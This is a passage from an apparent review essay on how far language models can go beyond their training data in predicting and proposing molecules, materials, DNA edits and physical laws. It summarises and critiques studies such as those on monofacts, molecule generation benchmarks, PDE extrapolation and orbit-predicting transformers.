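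But Busch and colleagues chose the test molecules at random from the same datasets as the examples, so a test molecule could share its scaffold with one in the prompt. The experiment therefore did not test extrapolation to extreme values or new structures. They expect that testing only on scaffolds absent from the examples would make the task harder for every model, though probably less so for language models, whose training data may already cover those types of molecule.

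They also asked each model to estimate its uncertainty. The estimates were only weakly related to the actual error, with rank correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, about the same as for the conventional methods. So chemists can't yet use these estimates to decide which predictions to trust and which molecules to measure instead.

### One molecule and one edit

Replacing the characters of a SMILES string makes it harder for a model to recall a memorized value, but it also removes the chemical information the model could reason from. *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by describing each target molecule as an edited version of a source molecule.

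For example, suppose the task is to predict the smell of hexanol, CCCCCCO. It differs from hexylamine, CCCCCCN, only at the end of the chain, where hexanol has an oxygen group in place of a nitrogen group. The four versions of the question would be:

- **C0** gives the SMILES string of hexanol and asks how it smells.
- **C1** gives the string of hexylamine, explains how to replace the nitrogen group, and asks how the resulting molecule smells.
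- **C2** adds the true information that hexylamine smells fishy.
- **C3** replaces this with false information, for instance that hexylamine smells of vanilla.

The correct answer is the same every time. Su and colleagues used this design for two tasks on odor, two on drug activity, one on choosing starting materials for a synthesis, and one on reaction yield. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. In a separate check on the five tasks about single molecules, the models wrote the edited molecule correctly in 86% to 100% of cases, so they usually interpreted the edits correctly.

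Comparing C0 with C1 shows how much the models depended on being given the target directly. On the odor task with structural edits, the change made little difference. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.37 with the target's string (C0) and 0.40 with the edit (C1), on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the predicted smells match the recorded ones. This is some evidence that the models weren't simply looking up the answers. On the task of choosing starting materials, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 49% to 31% and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 42% to 7%. Part of this drop may come from having to apply the edit as well as plan the synthesis, but the models could apply nearly all of these edits when that was the only task. Recognizing a familiar target may have helped them in C0.

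Once the models knew the source molecule's property, it strongly influenced their predictions. One task asked whether a compound blocks BACE-1, an enzyme that drug developers target. In half the pairs of source and target molecules, the edit changed the answer. In C2, Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the source's activity every time, so it got every pair right where the activity stayed the same and every pair wrong where it changed.

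The model did the same on the other drug task, predicting activity against HIV. There, the true information reduced its accuracy from about 73% in C1, which omitted that information, to 50%. The other models also did much better on BACE-1 when the two activities matched, but none copied as consistently.

When Su and colleagues replaced the true BACE-1 activity with a false one, 91% of Claude Opus 4.8's predictions switched to match it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.5, 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. For reaction yields, 61% to 98% of predictions moved in the same direction as the false value.

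Su and colleagues conclude that high benchmark scores don't show that a model can reason reliably from structure to property. The evidence supports this, but the test design makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Closely related molecules usually have similar properties, and chemists rely on this too. Su and colleagues chose pairs of very similar compounds so that half the pairs differed in activity. Without better evidence, a model would reasonably predict that an edited molecule behaves like the original, but that prediction would be wrong for half the pairs. The models also had no way to detect that the information in C3 was false. In the yield task, the true value for a similar reaction is a useful starting point, and it made all four models more accurate.

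The more serious problem is that the models had little other basis for their predictions. Even when given the target's string, their accuracy on the BACE-1 pairs was between 51.5% and 57.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each target differed by only a small edit from a compound whose activity was available to the model in C2, so the targets were close to known compounds by any structural measure. But a small change in structure can completely change a property, and predicting the result takes knowledge of why the compound works. Distance from known molecules therefore only partly indicates how hard a prediction is.

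Specialized tools can supply some of the missing knowledge. Su and colleagues gave language models access to a program that predicts a molecule's smell from its structure. On odor questions where the edit had changed the smell completely, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's score rose from 0.16 to 0.31, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 0.04 to 0.25. The program cannot represent mixtures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on mixture questions fell from 0.19 to 0.15 when it used the program's predictions.

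## Proposing new molecules, materials and DNA sequences

Chemists also want models to propose new substances. A model can easily produce something new, so it should be judged by how often its new proposals are correct.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, relate this to the share of facts in the training data that occur exactly once, which they call monofacts. Their theory builds on a statistical method that long predates language models.

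### Estimating what the data have missed

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next item in a list belongs to a new group. The estimate is the share of items so far whose group occurs exactly once. Suppose a list of ten minerals contains four iron oxides, four silicon oxides, one copper sulfide and one zinc sulfide. Only the two sulfides belong to groups that occur once, so the estimated chance that the next mineral belongs to a new group is two in ten, or 20%. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park.

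The estimate works because an entry picked at random from the list can stand in for the next mineral to arrive. Its group is missing from the other nine entries only if that group occurred once, which has a chance of two in ten. A list with many groups that occur only once therefore suggests that much is still unseen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the term "missing mass" for the probability that a new example is absent from the training sample.

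*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this estimate to explain why language models state falsehoods. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match, on average, how often those statements occur. If a calibrated model has never seen 20% of true statements, it puts about 20% of its probability on unseen statements. Far more of these are false than true, and the model can't distinguish between them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

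This argument applies to facts that no rule determines, such as the year a novel came out, but not to facts that follow from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. Uzunoglu and colleagues think most discoveries fall between these extremes, because the known facts make a discovery plausible without settling it. They also point out that the original theory allows for almost no discovery, since it treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true.

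### The frontier and the price of a discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide statements into three groups:

- **Observed** statements occur in the training data.
- **Frontier** statements don't occur there, but the data make them plausible. Each has a probability of being true between α and β, where both limits lie between 0 and 1.
- **Arbitrary** statements don't occur there either, and nothing in the data distinguishes the few true ones from the false ones.

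For example, a new oxide whose electric charges balance, as they do in many known oxides, could be on the frontier, while a random list of elements and numbers would be arbitrary.

Let g be the average chance that a model's frontier proposals are true. The model then makes g/(1 − g) discoveries for every false proposal. That is one discovery for every four false proposals if g is 0.2, and one for every 99 if g is 0.01. A model can improve this ratio by staying close to what the data already imply, but its discoveries will then be less surprising.

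The ratio is the odds that a proposal is true, so it would apply equally to a human scientist's proposals. Whether four errors per discovery is acceptable depends on how long each proposal takes to test. The rate is excellent if a computer can run each test in a second, but poor if each one takes a month in a laboratory.

The theory also limits how often a model can make discoveries at all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected chance that an output is a discovery is at most

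β × (monofact rate + calibration error + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N)),

where N is the number of training examples. Take 10,000 examples, a monofact rate of 0.2 and δ = 0.05. The square root is then about 0.035. For a perfectly calibrated model with β = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 × 0.235, or about 12% of outputs. With β = 0.2 it is less than 5%.

The lower bound also depends on α and on how much of the model's unseen output is arbitrary. Suppose, in the same example, that α is 0.1, half of the unseen output is arbitrary, and true statements are extremely rare among the arbitrary ones. The lower bound is then only about 0.7%. The gap between 0.7% and 12% is wide, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice. The formulas therefore can't predict how many discoveries a real model will make, but researchers can test whether discoveries increase with the monofact rate.

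### Recovering materials and DNA edits

For the first test, Uzunoglu and colleagues used the Materials Project, a database of computed properties of materials (Berkeley Lab, 2026). They took training examples from the November 2024 version and tested on materials whose formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (knowledge cutoff June 2024) and Google's gemma-3-12b-it (August 2024). The prompt lists the elements in a material, some properties such as its stability, and the positions of its atoms, but not which element is at each position. The model has to give the exact formula.

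In this experiment, a monofact is a chemical system (a set of elements) that occurs once in the fine-tuning data. Water and hydrogen peroxide belong to the same system because both consist of hydrogen and oxygen. Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets of equal size and varied the share of examples that were monofacts between 0% and 100%. The models first trained on 10,000 examples with only the formula as the answer, then on 4,000 with written reasoning. Claude Opus 5 wrote that reasoning after seeing the correct formula.

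The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the exact formula in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Monofacts in the fine-tuning data | With atom positions | Without atom positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

More monofacts led to more discoveries for both models, after both stages of training, and with either one attempt or 16. More reasoning at test time raised the scores but did not remove the trend.

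The monofact rate explains only a modest part of the success. With no monofacts, gpt-oss-20b reached about three quarters of its best score. Most of the gain came as the rate rose from 50% to 100%, and the gain from 0% to 50% was hardly larger than the margin of error. The rates describe only the fine-tuning data, and the model must have learned a lot of chemistry from its much larger pretraining data.

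The task's difficulty varies greatly. One training example contains boron, cerium and magnesium, and its prompt lists eight atom positions. There are only 21 ways to divide eight atoms among three elements, so 16 different random guesses would include the right formula 76% of the time. Another example has five elements and 36 positions, which allows 52,360 formulas. A score of 27.8% would be more informative alongside the score of a program that guesses at random within these limits.

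The model did use the other information in the prompt. When the researchers removed everything except the list of elements, its success rate fell from 27.8% to 13.9%. Exact recovery is a strict test, because a different formula might also have the requested properties and would still count as an error.

The second test used DNA sequences that control how active a gene is. The model receives a sequence of 200 bases (the letters of the genetic code) and the desired change in activity in three types of human cell. It has to identify the position and the new base or bases of the single edit that produced this change. DNA sequences have no natural groups comparable to chemical systems, so a monofact here is a sequence that shares no more than 150 bases with any other training example.

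Discoveries again rose with the monofact rate in every setting. Such a sequence has 600 possible single-base replacements, plus many possible insertions, so 16 random guesses would rarely succeed. But the paper's worked example has its edit at position 100, in the middle of the sequence. If most edits are there, a model could learn to choose that position and would then have only three replacement bases to pick from.

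### Why one-off examples might help

A training set with more monofacts usually covers more chemical systems. Ten thousand examples with no repeats cover 10,000 systems, but if every system occurs at least twice, they cover at most 5,000. The benefit might therefore come from variety, which also helped small models learn general rules in the studies by Goddard and colleagues and by Li and Webb.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built sets of 10,000 examples, each covering 5,000 systems. With no monofacts, each system had two examples. At a monofact rate of 40%, 4,000 systems had one example and the other 1,000 had six each. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate, so the number of systems can't be the whole explanation. However, the model could also learn from the systems with six examples how the proportions of the same elements vary. The comparison doesn't separate this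 benefit from that of the monofacts.

The link between monofacts and discoveries disappeared when gpt-oss-20b trained on the reasoning examples three or five times instead of once. The extra passes helped at low monofact rates but hurt at high ones, where the model's calibration became much worse. This agrees with the theory, since calibration error lowers the guaranteed number of discoveries. Intuitively, a model that has seen an example five times no longer treats it as rare.

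The results on false formulas fit the theory less well. Uzunoglu and colleagues expected monofacts to make a model put more probability on unseen formulas, which should increase both discoveries and errors. This happened with new materials from the same database version as the training examples. On the later materials, though, 98% to 99% of the model's output was unseen at every monofact rate, so there was almost no room for an increase. The extra discoveries replaced errors instead, so the model's guesses became more accurate. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the data, since the later materials contain a noticeably different mix of elements. But the theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't explain why accuracy improved on the materials that came closest to real discoveries.

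The ability also did not transfer by itself from one science to another. Models fine-tuned only on DNA did much worse on materials, and the monofact rate of the DNA data made no difference. For models fine-tuned on a mixture of DNA and materials examples, a higher monofact rate in the DNA data generally helped, though not at every step. The best mixture did slightly better than training on materials alone.

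### How new the materials were

These experiments are relevant to the Novelty Horizon's claim that a model can't reliably handle measurements that first became available after its training data end. The DNA test provides little evidence about this claim because the researchers fine-tuned both models on thousands of other examples from the same dataset. Although the dataset came out after the models' original cutoffs, fine-tuning extended their training data to the same date as the test.

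The materials test is better because its formulas entered the database after the version used for fine-tuning. A model recovered more than a fifth of them within 16 attempts, so a formula's later addition does not by itself prevent a model from generating it.

But a material may have been published before it was added to the database. According to the Materials Project's *Database Versions*, most of the additions between the two versions came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that published its predicted crystals in 2023. The database added 15,483 GNoME materials in December 2024 and roughly 30,000 more in April 2025. The models' pretraining data could therefore have included information about these crystals.

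Some formulas may even have been in the database earlier. The Materials Project removed 2,047 GNoME materials from its November 2024 version to prepare for the larger release. In February 2025 it added 1,073 recalculated ytterbium compounds, having temporarily withdrawn all its ytterbium compounds in 2023. Uzunoglu and colleagues don't report how many of their test materials came from these groups.

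In a sample of 1,000 test materials, 72.3% belonged to chemical systems absent from the fine-tuning data. Of the other 277, only one had the same pattern of proportions as a fine-tuning material, and 11 had the same unit cell, the repeating block of a crystal. Before fine-tuning, the structure files of the test materials were also harder for both models to predict than those of the fine-tuning materials.

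A new set of elements can still be close to a known one, for example when potassium replaces sodium. The paper's measures don't show how many test materials were such substitutions. All the test materials consist of known elements, and the prompt names those elements, so most of these successes are probably only a short way beyond the data. Still, the fine-tuning data did not contain these correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit at the edge of the data.

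### Molecules made to order

Each question in the materials test has one correct answer, whereas drug designers can usually accept several, because many different molecules may bind to the same protein. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, asked seven language models for molecules with a given property and scored the answers with programs that calculate or predict that property. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama 3.

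The models often succeeded with general properties, such as being easy to make or able to pass from the blood into the brain. They almost always failed when the molecule had to bind to a particular protein. A general property depends on features of the whole molecule that recur throughout the chemical literature, while binding depends on how the molecule fits one protein.

When asked for molecules with a specific property value, models got the direction of change right more reliably than its size, as in Cha and Lee's property predictions. Tao and colleagues requested molecules with different levels of lipophilicity and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between requested and calculated values, but individual molecules often missed the target by a wide margin.

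Asking directly for a property also didn't always get the best results from the models. Llama 3.1 8B produced molecules that counted as drug-like 50% of the time when asked for a drug-like molecule, and 62% of the time when asked for one that can enter the brain. The two properties tend to go together, and the second request apparently led the model to more suitable molecules.

Tao and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 ten examples of molecules that bind strongly to the target protein. The table shows the share of its outputs that succeeded, and the share that succeeded without repeating another output or a molecule in the reference data.

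| Target protein | Successful, no examples | Successful, ten examples | Successful and new, no examples | Successful and new, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRD2 | 15.0% | 54.2% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| JNK3 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 9.2% |
| GSK3β | 3.2% | 69.8% | 3.2% | 11.2% |

Examples help a model find new molecules, even though most of the additional successes are copies or repeats. With examples, the rate of new, successful molecules more than tripled for GSK3β and rose about fifteenfold for JNK3. Tao and colleagues conclude that the gains in such molecules are only marginal, which is fair for DRD2 but not for the other two targets.

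"New" is also a weak condition here. A molecule counts as new if it is absent from a standard collection of about 250,000 molecules and from the data for the three proteins, so a new molecule may differ from a known drug by only one atom. When GPT-3.5 was given no examples, at least 97% of its outputs met this condition, including nearly all its failures.

Larger models gave valid and successful answers more often, but repeated themselves more. For Llama 3, 56% of outputs from the version with 8 billion weights were successful, new and unrepeated, compared with 21% from the version with 70 billion. Larger models concentrate on their best guesses, so the lower share doesn't mean they are worse at going beyond known molecules. A chemist could reduce the repetition by listing earlier proposals in the prompt.

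### New combinations of familiar goals

Fine-tuning can improve the success rate considerably. In *GeLLM³O*, Dey, Hu and Ning (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights to change a molecule so that several properties improve at once. The six properties include drug-likeness, absorption in the gut, low risk of causing mutations, and binding to DRD2. They trained the models on pairs of similar molecules that differ in one fragment, with the second molecule better on every requested property.

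Dey and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on five combinations of properties that had been left out of training. Each property had occurred in training, but never in that combination. With 20 attempts per molecule, the fine-tuned models improved all the requested properties for 74% to 98% of the test molecules. The best competing model on each test did so for 30% to 76%, and Claude 3.5, given five examples in the prompt, did so for 30% to 66%.

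These models handled new combinations of known goals, which is consistent with both the short-reach view and the general-rules view. The unseen combinations were no harder than the familiar ones. The fine-tuned Mistral averaged 89% on the five unseen combinations and 76% on five it had trained on. The likely reason is DRD2, which was part of four of the familiar tests but only one new test, and that test had the lowest scores. How hard a property was to achieve therefore mattered more than whether the combination was new.

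The molecules also stayed fairly close to their starting points. Their average similarity to the original was between 0.46 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means two molecules have the same structural features. In one case, the model replaced a sugar group with a ring containing nitrogen, a common way to help a drug enter the brain. Such edits are useful to drug designers, who often want to keep most of a promising molecule, but they are weak evidence that the model can find very different structures. Dey and colleagues also relied on predicted properties and did not make any of the molecules.

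### Molecules for a different purpose

In *Beyond Drug Discovery*, Blaschke, Kienzle and colleagues (2026) tested methods developed for drug design on nanotechnology problems. Their Nanotechnology Molecular Optimization benchmark has three tasks: designing a molecule that blocks heat between two gold contacts, designing one that turns heat into electricity between such contacts, and designing one that helps detect terahertz radiation, which lies between microwaves and infrared light. A physics simulation scores each proposed molecule, and a method may use up to 10,000 simulations per run.

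The table shows how many of each method's five runs found a molecule that beat the best one in the published literature and that chemists could plausibly make.

| Method | Heat to electricity | Heat blocking | Terahertz detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-RAG | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GenMol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| REINVENT | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MolGA | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Genetic GFN | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Blaschke and colleagues' method | 5 | 4 | 5 |

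None of these methods uses a general-purpose language model. f-RAG uses a language model trained on molecules written as strings, and adds promising fragments as it searches. REINVENT trains a model to generate molecules as strings, then improves it with reinforcement learning. Genetic GFN combines a similar network with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best molecules found so far. GenMol fills in hidden parts of a string rather than generating it from left to right. MolGA is a plain genetic algorithm and needs no training.

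f-RAG and GenMol are among the best methods on a standard drug-design benchmark, yet both failed in every run here. Their scores were close to zero on most tasks. Blaschke and colleagues attribute this largely to pretraining on huge collections of drug-like molecules, which left the methods unable to adapt to a new purpose.

Their own comparisons support only part of this explanation. When they retrained REINVENT on artificial molecules instead of drug-like ones, it succeeded in all five terahertz runs, up from one, but still in none of the others. Genetic GFN, however, achieved higher terahertz scores with the drug-like data than with the artificial data, so knowledge of drugs was useful for a very different purpose.

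The notation used for molecules was a bigger obstacle on the other two tasks. A molecule between two gold contacts has to attach at both ends, and the usual string notation has no natural way to mark where. f-RAG and GenMol used the first and last non-hydrogen atoms in the string. Blaschke and colleagues developed a notation in which a method chooses the attachment points as it builds the molecule. With this notation and the artificial training data, Genetic GFN succeeded in all five electricity runs and four of the five heat-blocking runs. Without the notation, it had succeeded in none of the electricity runs and one of the heat-blocking runs. But the fixed attachment points can't explain every failure of f-RAG and GenMol, because MolGA used the same ones and succeeded in all five terahertz runs.

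The full method of Blaschke and colleagues starts with a small transformer pretrained on 300,000 random combinations of chemical building blocks. Pretraining teaches it to assemble valid molecules, but it learns about heat and radiation only from the simulation scores during the search. Its best heat-to-electricity molecule reached 8.5 on a standard measure of efficiency, where a value above 3 would be technologically relevant. Its best terahertz molecule scored 9.9, while the previous record was 7.9.

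These values are more extreme than any previously reported, and the property predictors in *BOOM* did badly on extreme values. This method can propose a slightly better molecule, get its score from the simulation and continue from there, so it doesn't have to predict such values from old data. Its training data become more extreme along with its proposals. This works only as far as the simulation is accurate. For the highest-scoring terahertz molecules, a more detailed calculation gave considerably smaller but still strong values, and Blaschke and colleagues treat all their molecules as candidates that need further checks.

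## Tests in physics and in proposing research ideas

A physical law can hold far beyond the observations that led to it. Newton worked out the law of gravitation from the motions of the Moon and planets, and engineers now use it to steer spacecraft. Physics therefore lets researchers test whether a model gives the right answer in a new case and whether it has learned the law behind that answer.

### A simulated short circuit

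Kimuya and colleagues support the Novelty Horizon, their proposed hard limit, with a single physics experiment. Two of them had earlier measured a short circuit, in which current flows along a path with almost no resistance, using a circuit with three diodes that limit the voltage. For the new study, the team asked a language model to write Python programs that generate such measurements. One prompt gave little more than the supply's voltage and current and the type of sensor, while the other also described the diodes and the measuring procedure.

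The table shows the results for a 2.5-volt supply. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in readings comes from rare, extreme values. On the scale used here, it is 0 for a normal distribution. It is about 65 for a current that is steady except for jumps to another level in 1.4% of readings.

| | Measured | Program from the basic prompt | Program from the full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average voltage | 0.913 V | 2.501 V | 0.054 V |
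| Average current | 8.5 A | 50.0 A | 4.9 A |
| Kurtosis of the current | 0.6 | about 0 | 65.4 |

Both programs were clearly wrong. The first implied a power of 125 watts, 16 times the measured 7.7 watts (Kimuya and colleagues call this a difference of three orders of magnitude). But the basic prompt didn't mention the diodes, so nobody could have predicted from it that the voltage would stay below 1 volt. The second program is a fairer test because the model had the full procedure, and it still put the voltage at about one seventeenth of the measured value. Kimuya and colleagues attribute the extreme kurtosis to a program that jumps between one formula for when the diodes conduct and another for when they don't.

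For their main argument, they compared each recorded resistance with the recorded voltage divided by the recorded current. The two typically differed by 0.006 ohms in the measured data but by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, which is a computer's rounding error. They conclude that the model calculated one reading from the other.

This doesn't follow. The prompt asked for a voltage, a current and a computed resistance, so the program divided the voltage by the current. If the readings are 2.497 volts and 0.251 amperes, the program records their quotient as the resistance, and the difference between the recorded resistance and that quotient is zero no matter how noisy the readings are. Kimuya and colleagues write that the first type of program adds separate random noise to the voltage and the current before dividing. The real experiment would also fail a test like this, because its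 recorded power matches voltage times current to within 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. The 0.006-ohm difference in the real data probably comes from rounding or averaging the resistance at a different stage.

They also asked for the numbers directly, without a program, and found differences of around 10⁻¹⁵ ohms. A model writing out the digits itself would have to get about 14 decimal places right in every division to come that close, so a program probably did the arithmetic there too.

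Another comparison uses Kimuya's "Modified Ohm's Law", which adds a term for the diodes. The researchers expected this law to fit the measured data with an R² above 0.95. The actual values were slightly below zero, so the law predicted the measured voltages worse than their average would have. The law fit the generated data even worse, but it is a poor standard for judging a simulated circuit because it can't explain the variation in the real one.

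The experiment covers one circuit and one model, GPT-5.2. Kimuya and colleagues date the model to March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released its first GPT-5 model. They don't compare the model's programs with what an engineer would have written from the same prompts. The results show that a model can write a bad simulation of an unusual circuit, but they are very weak evidence of a limit on all language models.

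### Continuing a process from numbers alone

Language models do better when the prompt gives them data to continue. Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, tested this with partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how a quantity that varies across space changes over time. Their main example was the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how the components of a metal alloy separate:

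∂u/∂t = 0.001 ∂²u/∂x² − 2(u³ − u).

Here u describes the alloy at position x and time t. The first term on the right evens out differences between neighboring points, and the second pushes u at each point towards 1 or −1, which stand for the separated components.

The researchers solved the equation from 50 random starting states and converted each value to a three-digit whole number. They wrote each solution as one list, with commas between positions and semicolons between times. Llama-3.1-8B and other open models received only this list, without instructions or any mention of the equation, and had to write the next state.

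With ten or more time steps, Llama-3.1-8B was about as accurate as two simple numerical methods that use the equation, and sometimes more accurate. Doubling the number of steps roughly halved the error. Part of this improvement occurs because the steps always cover the same total time, so doubling their number halves the length of each, and the alloy changes less from one to the next. Bao and colleagues chose settings in which the alloy still changed enough that copying an earlier state wouldn't work.

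The models' errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of positions they had to predict, whereas a stable numerical method normally does no worse on a finer grid. When a model continued from its own predictions for several steps, its errors grew gradually, which resembles the decline with length in the route-finding experiments. Results were similar for equations describing heat, waves and growing populations. In one of the heat experiments, the models' predictions kept the total amount of heat roughly constant, as the physics requires.

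The random starting states make it very unlikely that the models had memorized the solutions, so they must have picked up a pattern from the numbers. The results show that models trained on text can produce physically sensible numbers for cases they have not seen, at least when the prompt shows how the process has behaved so far. The models may not have found the equation, though, because a model could predict one step ahead quite well by extending recent changes at each position and its neighbors.

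### New calculations from known methods

Physicists usually know the equations and want to find out what follows from them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems of this kind from specialists, in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. The typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess.

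Five AI agents tried every problem once with web search and once without. They could also write and run programs. The table shows how many they solved.

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average of $2.33 each. Many problems need formulas that are in the research literature but not in the prompt, so the high scores without web search suggest that the leading models have memorized much of that literature.

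Most contributors, though, had changed a published calculation so that it had a new answer, so memory alone wasn't enough. In one problem, an agent has to start from a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and find the corresponding result in four dimensions. It has to adapt the equations and then solve them with a program that can handle points where the usual method fails. A physicist who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day. Gemini and GLM found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem.

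Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their own solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that an answer reached a model beforehand. But Astra disagreed with the official solution to several problems, and each time the specialists found an error in their own work. A model that had memorized those solutions would have repeated the errors.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strict limit at the edge of the training data and fit the short-reach view much better. The final answers were new, but Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. The results also show how useful a short reach can be when a model can carry out a long calculation and check parts of it with a program.

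One problem that no agent solved went in the opposite direction, giving a curve and asking for a differential equation that would produce it. Many equations can fit a curve, and the intended answer depended partly on a loose reading of the question. This problem alone can't show that models are generally bad at inferring equations from data, but other researchers have tested that ability directly.

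### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, a rule that predicts their positions very well. Newton's later theory explained the ellipses by a force and also applied to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's theory.

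A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its training data contained only the coordinates of suns and planets over time, so it was not a general language model. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law, that force is

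F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. On our own solar system, the model saw 1% of the correct forces and predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues gave its predictions for five samples of solar systems to a program that searches for a matching formula. The program found a different wrong law each time. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and distance had no effect at all.

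The same program found Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself worked. But the strange formulas may make the transformer's mistakes look more orderly than they were. If predictions are bad enough, a formula search can fit their errors and return a different formula for each sample, even though the model isn't following any of them.

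The task is also difficult because the full force on a planet can't be determined from its path. The gravitational force on a planet is proportional to its mass, so the mass cancels out of its acceleration, and light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which can be determined from the bodies' motions, and the resulting law was still wrong.

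A likely reason is that the model didn't need the law of gravity for its original task. Training penalized it only for errors in predicted positions, and Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict positions in a simulation where planets don't affect each other. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained models to predict moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Telling such boards apart does little to help a model predict the next move.

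The Othello models had still learned a lot about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to identify which color had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it had not. Prediction can therefore teach a model useful parts of a structure without teaching it the whole. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on the orbit experiment, calls the reason for the failure unclear. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network recovered the law of gravitation, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

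They also ran a small test on three general language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave the positions of one planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the other 440. For a single planet, the force is a constant divided by the squared distance. All three models must have read about that law many times, but most of their predictions were poor. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were. As in the tests with random languages, the models had trouble working out what kind of rule to look for, although the test used only five solar systems, which is too few to tell much about how often this happens.

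### Models trained only on old texts

The orbit model was not trained on any physics texts. Patel suggests a more ambitious kind of test, in which a model trained only on old texts has to find a later theory. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a version in which the training data stops at 1911 and the model has to find general relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), summarizes a report in *Nature* on early attempts.

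Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900. He then described to it observations that physicists of the time could already make, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in small packets of energy. Most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the observations.

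The one good answer is hard to interpret because a model given enough attempts will sometimes write a sentence that resembles a later discovery, and a reader who knows the discovery will notice it. The answer would be more impressive if the model had repeated it reliably or worked out something that physicists could measure.

The failures are weak evidence too. Hla also gave Machina Mirabilis the elevator thought experiment, which conveys the equivalence principle, the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. The model failed even with this help. It was probably too weak at physics in general to test whether language models can make that step, and this weakness is hard to fix because old text is scarce.

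Nick Levine, an independent computer scientist, and his colleagues found that a model they trained with a cutoff of 1930 could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents often carry the wrong date, and mistakes in digitizing them can mix in later material. For example, a modern introduction to a book from 1905 could mention the discoveries that the model is supposed to make. A success would therefore be unconvincing unless the researchers had searched the training data for the answer.

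### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

Researchers can also ask present-day models to propose research without having them act as if it were an earlier date. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents that solve physics problems very well are much worse at choosing them. When asked for new problems, the agents concentrate on details that a human might find uninteresting. They are also poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is still worth solving. The researchers stress that these are impressions they haven't measured.

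In a larger study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers in language processing reviewed ideas without knowing whether a human expert or a language model had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel. But when researchers later carried out ideas of both kinds, scores fell further for the model's ideas than for the experts', and the experts' ideas then scored higher on many measures. Reviewers can easily see that an idea is unusual, but someone may have to try it to find out whether it works.

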